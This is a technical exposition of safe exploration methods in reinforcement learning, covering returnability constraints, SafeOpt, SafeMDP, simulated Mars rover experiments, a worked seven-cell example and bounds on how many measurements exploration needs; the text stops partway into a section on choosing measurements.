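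**An MDP for the return policy.** The agent next solves an ordinary MDP with the average transition probabilities. Reaching home gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, and each action elsewhere gives a reward of c(s, a), the correction. The best policy in this MDP is the return policy, and its value v(s) is a lower bound on the probability of getting home from state s.

**A constrained MDP for exploration.** The outbound policy comes from another MDP, again with average transition probabilities, in which the run ends with probability κ at each step. The agent maximizes the expected reward plus an exploration bonus, subject to the condition

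E[Σ (κ v(s) + (1 − κ) c(s, a))] ≥ ρ

The sum runs over the steps of the outbound trip. The term κ v(s) is the probability that the recall comes now, times the lower bound on the probability of getting home from the current state. The term with c(s, a) corrects for uncertainty about where the outbound policy will lead.

Solving the two MDPs one after the other loses nothing further, because the return policy affects the second problem only through v(s), and a higher v(s) can only make the condition easier to meet. The bonus can come from almost any standard exploration method, including R-max. The agent is then still optimistic about what it might find, but also cautious about whether it can get back.

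A linear program gives the best outbound policy, which usually chooses among several actions at random. Moldovan and Abbeel found that following this policy literally could send the agent on random walks. Their agent therefore takes whichever of the policy's possible actions has the highest safety value. It then observes the result, updates its belief and plans again, until nothing is left to explore. If no policy meets the condition, the 2011 version drops the exploration goal and maximizes safety.

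Each time it makes a new plan, the algorithm also makes the current state the new home. This does no harm if every move is certain to be reversible, because the agent can retrace its moves one by one to where it began. With less certainty, the risks can add up. If each of 100 moves had an independent 98% chance of being reversible, the agent would have only about a 13% chance of getting back to the start. Most moves on flat ground carry far less risk, but the definition does not guarantee it. Turchetta and colleagues therefore describe the guarantee as one that holds at every time step, not over the whole run. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, warn that an agent that is safe only with high probability at each step will eventually take a dangerous action if it runs for long enough. This follows if the risk per step stays above some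 fixed positive number.

### Grid worlds and a simulated Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel first tested the method in small grids where each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop any distance but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees the heights of the squares around it. An R-max explorer with a bonus for uncovering new squares repeatedly dropped into places it could not leave. The safe explorer avoided these moves. In one grid, it rejected a move at first, then made it after seeing enough of the map to find a way back. In randomly generated grids up to 40 by 40 squares, the safe explorer also uncovered a larger share of the map than explorers without the safety constraint.

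The larger experiment used height data from a real 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 5,000 squares with 20-metre sides. The simulated rover could drive down slopes of up to 45° but could climb slopes of only up to 5°, so it could easily enter places it could not leave. Its prior belief came from satellite measurements. It could also measure the heights around it, with a standard error of 1 millimetre right beside it and about 10 centimetres at 100 metres.

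Each run lasted 15,000 steps. Moldovan and Abbeel measured progress by the fall in the height model's *entropy*, or total uncertainty. Entropy falls by the same amount each time the rover halves the standard deviation of one square's height.

| Constraint | Fall in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.86 ± 1.47 s |
| ρ = 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.94 ± 7.14 s |
| ρ = 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.57 ± 3.19 s |
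| None | 3,214 | 1.62 ± 0.26 s |

The unconstrained rover soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than half as much as the most cautious safe rover. At ρ = 0.70, the rover learned about eleven times as much as it did without a constraint. A rover with a constraint based on the average model did as badly as the unconstrained one, even at a level of 0.98, so the correction term made a practical difference. At ρ = 1, the rover could not explore at all, because its return could not be guaranteed.

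More caution therefore does not always mean less learning. Among the three safe explorers, those with a lower ρ gained more information. But having no constraint is equivalent to setting ρ to 0, so somewhere between 0.70 and 0, lowering ρ must start to reduce the information gained. Moldovan and Abbeel did not test where this happens.

The experiment used only one simulated terrain, and the paper gives a single entropy figure for each level with no spread, so it is unclear how typical these numbers are. On a plain without craters, the unconstrained explorer might well have learned the most. A fall in entropy also does not measure how often a rover gets stuck, so the experiment does not test whether the rover can return with the stated probability. That probability depends on the belief, so it may be wrong if the satellite data misrepresent the ground or a ledge is too small to show up in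 a 20-metre square.

Roderick and colleagues point out another limit of the 2012 method. It assumes the agent can work out the transition probabilities from observable features of the states. Once the Mars rover learns the heights, it knows which moves will succeed. A robot that has to find out how its own wheels behave on sand faces a harder problem.

The planning times would have been acceptable for such a rover. It covers only about one square during the 16.6-minute radio delay, so even 11 seconds of planning per square adds little time. Over 15,000 steps, planning takes about 24 hours at ρ = 0.98, compared with about 7 hours without a constraint. But a helicopter cannot wait several seconds for each action. Turchetta and colleagues object that solving a large linear program at every step takes a lot of computation even for small state spaces.

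### Returning, staying above a threshold and staying in a region

In their 2011 version, Moldovan and Abbeel listed returnability alongside two other definitions of safety and gave a typical use for each. Returnability suits a crawling robot that searches an earthquake site and must not get stuck in the rubble. A chemical plant that experiments with its process needs a minimum expected revenue, which is close to a cost budget. A helicopter has to stay within ranges of pitch, speed and position from which it would still land safely if the controls shut down, and experienced pilots can specify these ranges.

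Two alternatives to returnability are common in later work. One requires the safety function to meet a threshold, r(s) ≥ h, in every state the agent visits. The other requires the agent to stay in an *invariant region*, a set of acceptable states in which it can remain forever if it chooses the right actions. Even in simple cases, the same behavior can be safe under one of these definitions and unsafe under another.

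Suppose a rover drives down a smooth slope into a wide, flat crater and cannot climb out. Every square it visits may be well above the threshold, and the crater floor is an invariant region, since the rover can drive around there indefinitely. Roderick and colleagues call such places "safe islands". An agent on one may suffer no physical damage, but it can no longer use anything it might have learned elsewhere, and it may have to settle for a poor policy forever. This is a failure if the mission's purpose is to explore, but not if the rover has reached its final parking place.

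A delivery robot can have the opposite problem. Let r be its distance from the nearest person and the threshold h be one metre. If the robot passes half a metre from a child and then drives back to its depot, it has violated the threshold but still met the return requirement. That requirement rules out harm along the way only if the harm also makes return impossible.

A state can be above a threshold and still lie outside an invariant region. Roderick and colleagues give the example of a tightrope walker who has just lost balance. The walker is still on the rope, but no action can now prevent the fall. Checking only the present state against a threshold would reveal the danger too late. An invariant region excludes this state because the walker cannot remain in acceptable states from there.

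Whether an agent can return also depends on how its state is defined. If the state includes battery charge, a rover that can't recharge can never return to exactly the same state after driving, so every trip counts as unsafe. But a rover can break an instrument and still return to its home state if the state includes only its position. The designer has to decide which changes the agent must be able to reverse.

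One way to relax the requirement is to let the agent return to any state in a set instead of a single state. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, require every plan to end in a known invariant region under all the models that still fit the data. The agent can make a new plan before the old one ends, so it doesn't have to spend time repeatedly going back.

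*Learning to Undo* (2025) uses a much cruder measure. After each action, its agent checks whether it gets back to the earlier state within K steps, and it keeps a running average of the results as that action's reversibility score. Because the score counts only actual returns, an agent that moves on to something better will lower the score of a reversible action. The agent also has only the designer's chosen starting value to go on when it first drives over a ledge.

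Turchetta and colleagues tested explorers that used only one of two requirements, a threshold or returnability. They used a smaller area, 120 by 70 metres, at the same Mars coordinates, with a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. An explorer that checked only the threshold soon reached a state with no safe path to its next target. An explorer that checked only returnability relied on a movement model in which every square was reachable, so it crossed the crater's edge and eventually attempted a slope that was too steep. Their algorithm, SafeMDP, requires a new state to meet the threshold and to have a route back through states that also meet it.

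## How a certified safe set grows

SafeMDP extends an algorithm for an easier problem, in which the agent never has to travel. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced that algorithm, SafeOpt. In one of the paper's examples, a patient with a spinal cord injury has an array of electrodes implanted along the spine. Some stimulation patterns help the patient's rehabilitation and others are painful, and nobody knows in advance which are which. But similar patterns tend to have similar effects, so a doctor can start with a pattern known to be tolerable and work outward to similar ones. After testing one pattern, the doctor can test any other one next.

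### When any certified option can be tried directly

In SafeOpt, an agent chooses from a finite list of options. Its choice doesn't affect which options are available later, so it can't get trapped. The number r(s) measures both how good option s is and how safe it is. The agent looks for the option with the highest r(s) and must never test one where r(s) is below the safety threshold h.

The agent keeps a confidence interval for each option. After every test, it computes new intervals from the Gaussian process and keeps only the part of each that overlaps the old one. A new interval can be wider than the old one because the multiplier in the proof grows with time. Keeping only the overlap ensures that a lower bound never falls, so a certified option stays certified.

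The agent certifies options with the Lipschitz bound, starting from the lower bounds of options it has already certified. It then picks out two groups of certified options that are worth testing:

- An *expander* is an option where a favorable measurement, equal to the upper bound, would allow the agent to certify something new.
- A *potential maximizer* is an option that could still be the best. If one certified option is sure to score at least 2.1, an option with an upper bound of 1.5 is not a potential maximizer.

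SafeOpt tests whichever option in the two groups has the widest interval. It can stop once no interval in either group is wider than the tolerance ε. It does not test certified options outside the two groups, even if they are still very uncertain, because learning more about them would neither enlarge the certified set nor change which option is best.

Expanders are needed because the route to the best option may lead through poor ones. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tests the certified option with the highest upper bound. They ran both methods on 100 random functions over a 50-by-50 grid, using 100 safe starting points for each function. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck at a local peak because the points at the edge of its certified set were safe but scored low, so it never tested them or explored beyond them. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable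 value on average.

SafeOpt was also tested on recorded data. In one test it recommended films, and the safety threshold was the average of all ratings. For a user who had given *Return of the Jedi* top marks, SafeOpt's first four recommendations all scored above the threshold. The fourth recommendation from a standard method with no safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the user rated below the threshold. On rare occasions, SafeOpt also recommended an unsafe film. The other test used muscle responses to 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal injuries. The standard method again soon chose an unsafe option, while SafeOpt explored a large part of the safely reachable options.

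Later the same year, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) ran the first test on a real robot. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, they used SafeOpt to tune two numbers in the controller of a small four-rotor drone. There were 10,000 possible pairs, and some were certain to cause a crash. In each test, the drone flew for five seconds and had to move one meter. In 30 tests, the algorithm never chose a pair that performed below the threshold. An ordinary optimizer would have started with the pair it was most uncertain about, which makes the drone unstable.

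For this experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues removed the Lipschitz constant, which users would otherwise have to guess. Their version certifies an option when the Gaussian process's lower bound is at or above the threshold. To test whether an option is an expander, it adds an invented measurement equal to the option's upper bound, recomputes the Gaussian process, and counts the newly certified options. This is slow, so the program checks candidates from most to least uncertain and stops at the first expander. The threshold also has to be somewhat lower than the starting controller's performance, because if the two were equal, there would be no margin for certifying nearby options.

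In robotics, good performance and safety are often different things. A controller may follow its target closely on average but overshoot badly on the way. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, therefore gave the algorithm separate safety functions, each with its own Gaussian process, and required an option to pass all of them. They also proved that certifying options from the Gaussian process alone does not weaken the safety guarantee, if the multiplier is as large as the theory requires. Without the Lipschitz bound, however, it is hard to prove that the agent explores everything it safely could. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026) applies this version to choosing settings for communication networks, where a bad choice could leave users with poor coverage.

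### When the agent has to travel

A rover can measure a square only by driving there, so every square on the way must be safe too. It may also be unable to drive back. Turchetta and colleagues designed SafeMDP for this case. They assume that each action has a fixed outcome that the agent knows, so only the safety function is unknown. SafeMDP aims only to enlarge the set of states known to be safe. It doesn't search for a best state, so it has no potential maximizers.

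A state can now meet the threshold and still be a bad place to go, so the algorithm keeps two sets. The *certified* states are those that meet the threshold with high probability. The *permitted* states are the certified ones that the agent can also reach and return from, and it takes measurements only in these. At the start, both sets equal the seed set. The algorithm then repeats six steps:

1. **Update the bounds.** For each state, compute the lower bound l(s) and the upper bound u(s) from all measurements so far, keeping only the overlap with earlier intervals.
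2. **Certify states.** A state s is certified if some permitted state s′ has l(s′) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.
3. **Check the routes.** A certified state becomes permitted if the agent can get there in one move from a state that is already permitted, and can get back to such a state by passing only through certified states. The way back may take any number of moves.
4. **Find the expanders.** A permitted state s is an expander if there is an uncertified state s′ for which u(s) − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h.
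5. **Travel.** Choose the expander with the widest interval and go there by the shortest path through certified states.
6. **Measure** the safety function there.

The algorithm stops when there are no expanders left or when none has an interval wider than ε.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same formula with different bounds. Step 2 uses the pessimistic lower bound to decide where the agent may go, and step 4 uses the optimistic upper bound to decide where it might learn something. If step 2 used the upper bound, the agent would enter states that might be unsafe. Step 4 can't use the lower bound because the agent would never find an expander, since any state that passed the test would already be certified.

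Step 2 applies the Lipschitz test described earlier, so every state it certifies is safe as long as the confidence intervals contain the true values and L is not too low.

The path in step 5 always exists. Each newly permitted state is one move from an older permitted state and has a safe route back to one, so the agent can travel safely from the seed set to any permitted state and back. The theorem requires a connected seed set because the agent may also need a safe path from one seed state to another. A single state where the agent can stay put meets this requirement.

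### Seven cells in a row

A small example shows the algorithm at work. Seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, lie in a row one unit apart, and the agent can move one cell left or right. The threshold h is 0, L is 1, and the seed set is cell 0. The true values, which the agent does not know, are:

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r(s) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

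Only cell 5 is unsafe. Neighboring values differ by at most 0.9, so L = 1 is a valid bound. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that measuring a cell gives an interval extending 0.3 on either side of its true value, that measuring it again does not narrow the interval, and that measuring one cell does not directly narrow the intervals of others. With a real Gaussian process, repeated measurements would narrow the interval, and measuring one cell would also narrow the intervals of correlated cells. The tolerance ε is 0.6, the width of a measured cell's interval.

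| Round | Certified | Permitted | Expanders | Cell measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.7 to 2.3 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | 3 | 0.9 to 1.5 |
| 5 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2, 3 | none | stop |

In round 1, the agent knows only that the value in cell 0 is at least 0, which certifies no other cell. It measures cell 0 and gets a lower bound of 1.7. In round 2, this bound guarantees a value of at least 0.7 in cell 1, so the agent may go there. Cell 2 is not yet certified, because its guaranteed value is only −0.3.

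Measuring cell 1 gives a lower bound of 2.1, which certifies both cell 2 and cell 3, since 2.1 − 2 is above 0. But cell 3 is two moves from the nearest permitted cell, so it is not permitted until round 4. SafeOpt could have tested cell 3 in round 3.

Cells 0 and 1 are no longer expanders in round 3, so the agent doesn't go back to them. The upper bound of cell 1 is 2.7, and the nearest uncertified cell is 3 units away, so even the most favorable reading at cell 1 could not certify a new cell.

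After round 4, the lower bound of cell 3 is 0.9, which guarantees a value of only −0.1 in cell 4. Cells 2 and 3 are still expanders because their upper bounds are high enough that cell 4 could be certified. But their intervals are as narrow as the tolerance, so the agent stops with cells 0 to 3 certified.

Cell 4 is safe, but the agent falls 0.1 short of certifying it. To certify it, the agent would need a lower bound of at least 1.0 in cell 3, where the true value is 1.2. A measurement accurate to ±0.2 would be enough if the tolerance were reduced to match. The agent could then enter cell 4 and measure it, but exploration would end there, because even an exact value of 0.4 in cell 4 could not certify cell 5, one unit away.

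**Cell 6** is also safe, but better instruments would not help the agent certify it. Even with exact knowledge of cells 0 to 4, the guaranteed lower bound on its value would be no higher than −1.6, and the only route to it leads through cell 5. If the agent were told in advance that cell 6 was safe, SafeOpt could add it to the seed set and test it, but SafeMDP could not, because no safe path connects cell 0 to cell 6.

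The result is sensitive to L. With L = 2, the lower bound of 1.7 in cell 0 would guarantee only −0.3 in cell 1, so the agent would never leave its starting cell. With L = 0.5, which is too low for this row, the measurement in cell 1 would wrongly certify cell 5, since 2.1 − 0.5 × 4 is 0.1. The agent would then enter cell 5 in round 6.

A reviewer of the paper by Turchetta and colleagues doubted that the method would be of much practical use, because users rarely know L and a cautious guess makes exploration slow. The reviewer also noted that many applications have no finite L. When a robot arm hits an obstacle, for example, its safety changes abruptly rather than at a limited rate.

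### A step that cannot be reversed

Now suppose we change only the step from cell 2 to cell 3, making it a drop, so the agent can go from 2 to 3 but not from 3 to 2.

The first three rounds go as before. In round 4, cell 3 is still certified, since the measurement in cell 2 guarantees it a value of at least 0.6, and it is still one move from a permitted cell. But the only way out of cell 3 now leads to cell 4, which is not certified. The agent would have no route back through certified cells, so step 3 of the algorithm excludes cell 3. The only remaining expander is cell 2, whose interval is already narrow enough, so the agent stops with cells 0, 1 and 2 permitted.

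The same reviewer also asked why an agent that is always in a safe state needs to be able to return. It needs to because cell 3 is now a "safe island" of the kind described earlier. If a second row of cells branched off from cell 0, an agent in cell 3 could never explore that row.

The condition allows the agent to return by a different route. If a detour led from cell 3 back to cell 1 through another cell, and that cell were certified, the agent could drop into cell 3 and return by the detour. The algorithm needs a separate set of certified states because the agent may rely on a cell for its return before visiting it.

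SafeMDP checks returnability much more simply than Moldovan and Abbeel's 2012 method. It searches for a path on a map instead of solving a linear program. This works because SafeMDP assumes every move has a known, certain result, so it doesn't cover a rover whose wheels sometimes slip.

### The Mars experiment

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on the 120-by-70-meter area of Mars described earlier. The simulated rover started on fairly flat ground, with a hill it could not climb on one side and the crater on the other. The area was divided into 8,400 squares, and the rover could try to drive from each square to any of its four neighbors.

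Safety here depends on the direction of travel, since driving down a slope may be fine when driving up it is not. The algorithm therefore treats each drive from one square to the next as a separate state that the rover passes through. For each drive, r is the height of the first square minus the height of the second. The threshold corresponds to a slope of 25°, so the rover was allowed to climb at most 47 centimeters per meter. This left some margin below its real limit of 30°, or 58 centimeters per meter.

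The rover did not know the heights, so it modeled them with a Gaussian process. The model used a length scale of 14.5 meters and treated heights as strongly related over several meters, so the rover could learn about many squares from a single measurement. Each run ended after 525 measurements or when the rover attempted an unsafe drive. SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area without attempting any unsafe drives. The rover went around the crater and kept some distance from the edge. Some drives closer to the edge were also safe, but the rover would have needed more data to certify them.

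Four other explorers ran on the same terrain, and all of them did worse.

The first explorer had both safety conditions but no expanders. It always measured the most uncertain permitted drive, whether or not the result could expand the safe set. It stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of measurements. Expanders therefore make exploration faster but not safer. This explorer might have caught up with a much longer run.

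The second was the explorer without the return condition, which soon got stuck. This is the one-way step from the seven-cell example, on real terrain. Each drive into the crater can be safe on its own, and the problem appears only when the rover tries to leave.

The third explorer had no safety constraint and chose its targets from the whole map. As described earlier, it crossed the crater's edge and attempted an unsafe slope because its return check treated Mars as flat. A return condition is only as reliable as the information about which moves will work, which here comes from the safety function.

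The last one moved at random and, after a while, attempted an unsafe drive. Turchetta and colleagues included it because many reinforcement learning agents explore by occasionally taking random actions. A random walk on ground with a crater and a steep hill is likely to reach one of them eventually.

These comparisons show that each part of SafeMDP is useful, but not how it compares with a rival method. Another reviewer objected that there was no comparison with Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, although the experiment borrowed its setting from them. Turchetta and colleagues say that their method needs less computation, but the same reviewer complained that the experiments do not measure this.

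The rover's safety in this experiment is also weaker evidence for the theorem than it may seem, because Turchetta and colleagues fixed βₜ at 2 instead of using the much larger, growing value that the proof requires. They explain that guaranteeing safety for a whole run makes the rover very conservative, because each step beyond familiar ground uses up part of the permitted failure probability. The fixed value is meant to keep each individual round safe, and the risk over 525 rounds can be much larger.

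The Gaussian process also had to be tuned to this terrain. With squares a meter wide, more cautious settings would not have let the rover judge a neighboring square before driving there. One reviewer asked how anyone could choose such settings for ground whose heights are unknown, and how much the rover's safety depended on them. The experiment used only one map and one set of tuned values, so it cannot settle either question.

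Choosing the most uncertain expander also has a practical drawback. The rule maximizes the information from each measurement without regard to distance, so the rover may drive back and forth between opposite ends of its permitted area. The theorem covers only the number of measurements, not the distance driven between them.

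## What complete safe exploration means and how long it takes

In the Mars experiment, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the area that the rover could safely reach. Turchetta and colleagues define this area precisely and prove that SafeMDP would cover it, up to the tolerance, after a finite number of measurements.

### The safely reachable region

Suppose an agent has a set S of safe states and knows the safety function in each of them to within ε. One *expansion step* adds every state s that meets three conditions:

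1. Some state s′ in S has r(s′) − ε − L · d(s, s′) ≥ h. The Lipschitz bound then guarantees that s is safe, even if the agent underestimates r(s′) by ε.
2. The agent can get to s in one move from S.
3. The agent can get back from s to S by passing only through states that are in S or meet the first condition.

The step is applied first to the seed set and repeated on each larger set until it adds nothing, which must happen on a finite map. The result is the *safely reachable region* R(ε). The agent cannot compute R(ε) in advance, because it depends on the true values of r, but R(ε) is a benchmark for judging the agent afterward.

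A smaller ε gives a region that is at least as large. The largest region is R(0), which corresponds to an agent that learns the exact value of r in every state it visits. In the row of seven cells, R(0.6) consists of cells 0 to 3, and R(0) also includes cell 4.

Exploration is *complete* if the agent's final permitted set contains all of R(ε) and lies within R(0). Without the R(0) limit, exploration would count as complete even if the agent declared the whole map safe. The definition allows a range of final sets because some states, such as cell 4, can be certified only with readings more accurate than ε, and the agent's intervals may or may not become that narrow.

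Turchetta and colleagues describe R(ε) as the most that any algorithm can hope to classify as safe. This is true only of algorithms that judge unvisited states by the Lipschitz bound. If the agent knew that r was a straight line, for example, it could calculate the value everywhere from two exact readings and certify states that no expansion step would add.

### The theorem

Under the assumptions listed earlier, which include a known limit B on the norm of r, the theorem guarantees two things with probability at least 1 − δ. The agent never enters an unsafe state, and its exploration is complete after at most t* measurements. Here t* is the smallest whole number for which

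t* / (β γ) ≥ C · |R(0)| / ε²

|R(0)| is the number of states in R(0). The confidence intervals extend √β standard deviations each way, and both β and γ take their values at t*. C is 8 / ln(1 + 1/σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and the prior variance is 1. It is about 1.7 for σ = 0.1 and 11.5 for σ = 1.

The remaining symbol, γ, is the *information capacity*, the most that t readings could reveal about r if the agent were free to take them wherever they told it most. Readings at a given list of states, with kernel table K, provide

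½ ln det(I + K/σ²)

units of information, and γ is the highest value of this over all lists of t states. With the kernel and noise from the earlier worked example, a first reading provides 2.31 units. A second reading in the same state adds only 0.34, one taken a meter away adds 1.59, and one taken far away adds another 2.31.

As readings fill the map, each new one is close to earlier ones and adds less information, so γ grows more slowly than t. This happens sooner when the kernel encodes a smoother r. On a finite map, γ eventually grows only like the logarithm of t, so t* always exists. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that γ can be approximated numerically to within a small constant factor for any given kernel.

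### Why exploration has to end

The proof starts from the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all the confidence intervals contain the true values, for every state and after every measurement. When this holds, the rest of the proof is deterministic.

A reading where the interval has width w provides at least w²/(Cβ) units of information. Since t readings can provide at most γ units in total, the agent can take at most Cβγ/ε² readings where the interval is wider than ε. SafeMDP always measures the expander with the widest interval, so if the permitted set stays the same for that many readings, every expander's interval must have shrunk to ε or less.

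At that point, the permitted set either grows or already contains R(ε). Suppose an expansion step would add a state s based on a permitted state s′. If s were still uncertified, s′ would be an expander, because its upper bound is at least r(s′). Its interval would then be at most ε wide, so its lower bound would be at least r(s′) − ε, which is high enough to certify s by the first condition. The same reasoning certifies the states on the way back, so s becomes permitted. If no expansion step would add a state, the permitted set already contains R(ε).

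Each time the permitted set expands, it gains at least one state, and it never gains a state outside R(0). It can therefore expand at most |R(0)| times. Multiplying this by the number of measurements between successive expansions gives the bound in the theorem.

### How many measurements this takes

Halving ε quadruples the right-hand side of the condition. The number of measurements then more than quadruples, because β and γ also grow with t.

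The bound is enormous because the original formula for β gives very wide intervals. For t = 100 and δ = 0.05, they extend about 363√γ standard deviations in each direction. The table compares that formula with later ones for a single unknown function, using the same t and δ with B = 1, σ = 0.1 and γ = 10.

| Source | Multiplier √β | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Turchetta and colleagues | √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)) | 1,148 |
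| Vignola and colleagues | B + √(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))) | 6.3 |
| Prajapat and colleagues | B + √(2γ + 2 ln(1/δ)) | 6.1 |
| Berkenkamp and colleagues | B + 4σ√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) | 2.5 |

The last formula seems to give too small a multiplier when the noise is low. At σ = 0.01, the multiplier is only 1.15. In a state that the agent has measured many times, the Gaussian process's mean is close to the plain average of the readings, which misses the true value by more than 1.15 standard errors about a quarter of the time, far more than the permitted 5%. The other two later formulas don't contain the factor σ, so a multiplier of about 6 is safer here.

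The proof works with any β that never decreases and keeps the intervals valid, so the tighter formulas can replace the original one. Suppose R(0) has 100 states, with ε = 0.1, σ = 0.1, B = 1 and δ = 0.05, and for simplicity that γ stays at 50. The right-hand side is then about 17,300, and t* is about 665 trillion measurements with the original β but about 110 million with the formula that Prajapat and colleagues use.

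Both numbers are worst-case upper limits. Even with β fixed at 2, as in the Mars experiment, the same calculation gives 1.7 million measurements, although the rover covered most of a much larger map with 525. The theorem shows that exploration ends, but its limit is too loose to help plan a mission.

### The size and dimension of the space

The bound contains the factor |R(0)|, so it grows when the same terrain is divided more finely. Making the squares a quarter as wide gives 16 times as many states and raises the bound at least 16-fold, though the ground is no harder to learn.

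*Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues, 2024) removed this factor. Its agent moves through a continuous space with known dynamics and may measure at any permitted point where the interval is at least ε wide. The paper applies the information budget once to the whole run, instead of restarting it each time the set grows, so the agent needs at most Cβγ/ε² measurements in total. In the example above, this reduces the bound from 110 million measurements to 1.1 million. SafeMDP also measures only where the interval is wider than ε, so the extra factor seems to come from how measurements are counted in its proof, not from the problem itself. The 2024 paper also limits the time each trip to a measurement and back can take, which gives a bound on the total exploration time.

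The dimension of the space still matters, through γ. In their 2025 paper on unknown dynamics, Prajapat and colleagues prove lower bounds on the number of samples that any algorithm needs to guarantee near-optimal control in the worst case. Up to a constant factor, for a space with d dimensions, these are

(σ²/ε²) · (ln(B/ε))^(d/2) for the squared exponential kernel

(σ²/ε²) · (B/ε)^(d/ν) for the Matérn kernel

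The squared exponential kernel assumes a very smooth function. The Matérn kernel allows rougher ones, and a lower ν means a rougher function. The Mars experiment used a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2.

Suppose B/ε is 100 and the agent halves ε. With the squared exponential kernel, the lower bound rises by a factor of 4.6 in two dimensions and 6.1 in six. With the Matérn kernel and ν = 5/2, it rises by a factor of 7 in two dimensions and 21 in six. A rover on a map has two dimensions, but a drone whose state includes its speed and tilt has more. For rough functions in many dimensions, no choice of measurements can avoid this increase in the worst case.

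### Safe regions that the agent cannot reach

Complete exploration may cover only a small part of the safe ground, because it leaves out safe places that lie beyond unsafe ones, such as cell 6 in the row of seven. If the seed set is a patch of flat ground surrounded by steep slopes, exploration may be complete after a few measurements.

The agent's safety margins can also cut off a region. Suppose r is 0.5 above the threshold throughout a long corridor of one-meter squares, and L is 1 per meter. Even an exact reading in one square guarantees only that r in the next is no more than 0.5 below the threshold, so the agent cannot continue. With squares a quarter of a meter wide, the same reading guarantees that r in the next square is at least 0.25 above the threshold, and the agent can follow the corridor if its tolerance is at most 0.25. A finer grid can therefore extend R(0) over more ground,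 as well as dividing the same ground into more states.

The same problem arises when an agent explores by gradually changing its policy instead of moving from square to square. Unsafe policies may separate some safe policies from the starting policy. Vignola and colleagues and Prajapat and colleagues limit their guarantees to policies that the agent can reach through a continuous series of safe ones. Vignola and colleagues point out that reducing the safety margin can connect separate regions.

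Some systems cannot approach a danger closely enough to learn about it and then retreat. The 2024 paper gives the example of a pendulum that can turn only counterclockwise, with an obstacle somewhere on its path. The pendulum must swing toward the obstacle to locate it, and by then it can no longer avoid a collision. Prajapat and colleagues exclude such systems by assumption. Their proof covers systems that can be steered freely over short distances, which include cars and drones.

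### Where later work proves a finite time

*A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) describes SafeOpt's confidence bounds as still the most popular way to find the safe set. They still rely on much the same assumptions, including a Lipschitz bound, noise without heavy tails and a safe starting point. Several recent papers relax one or more of these assumptions or extend the guarantee to harder settings, but some lack a proof that exploration ends.

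The 2025 paper by Prajapat and colleagues does keep it, for an agent that must learn its own dynamics and never gets a reset. Here the tolerance cannot be smaller than an amount proportional to the noise. Vignola and colleagues prove that their agent finds a near-optimal policy in a finite number of episodes when the dynamics are unknown. The proof requires γ³ to grow more slowly than the number of observations, which excludes some kernels for rough functions. Their agent is also reset for each episode, and its safety guarantee limits the expected cost of an episode, so it does not rule out every unsafe state.

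By contrast, Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025) do not prove that exploration finishes in finite time in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*. They allow noise that occasionally produces extreme readings, or that is stronger for some options than for others, as long as a computer can simulate it. For each reading, their algorithm simulates the noise many times and uses the largest value as a bound. In their tests with such noise, the usual intervals led to unsafe choices, while theirs did not.

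Their theorem has a condition for t* like the one above, but they do not show that any finite t* meets it. The term √β includes the square root of the sum of all the squared noise bounds. If the bounds stay about the same size, β grows in proportion to t, so t/(βγ) does not keep rising and may never reach the required level. Tokmak and colleagues say that a finite t* requires √β to grow no faster than √t, and they observed that rate in a simulation of a robot arm. Even that rate may be too fast, since γ also increases.

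### Safety at each step and over a whole run

The SafeMDP theorem's guarantee covers the whole run, which makes it much stronger than a guarantee for each step. If each of the 525 rounds in the Mars experiment had an independent 0.1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be about 41%.

If the Gaussian process is exactly right, guaranteeing the whole run doesn't require intervals hundreds of standard deviations wide. The rover's map has about 33,000 possible drives from one square to the next. Dividing δ = 0.05 equally among all these drives in all 525 rounds allows each lower bound a failure probability of about 3 in a billion. Each bound is then about 5.8 standard deviations below the mean, compared with the 1.4 that Turchetta and colleagues used. The formulas in the table assume less, since they cover any function within the norm limit B, even one chosen by an adversary.

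Some recent guarantees still cover only one step at a time. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (Tokmak, Karvonen and colleagues, 2026) generates many random functions that fit the data and uses their lowest and highest values at each option as the bounds. This requires no norm limit and allows sudden jumps, provided that the random functions represent the real one well. But the bounds hold with the stated probability at each iteration, not jointly over all of them. The method tuned a real pendulum's controller without a safety violation, with results shown after 20 iterations. A run of that length cannot rule out a substantial risk per step, because with an independent 5% risk at each iteration, about 36% of such runs would have no violation.

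## Choosing what to measure next

SafeMDP stays safe whichever permitted state it measures. In the Mars experiment, the explorer that ignored expanders was just as safe but covered less ground. A designer can therefore decide separately which permitted state the agent would learn the most from measuring next.

SafeMDP picks the expander s with the largest value of

u(s) − l(s)

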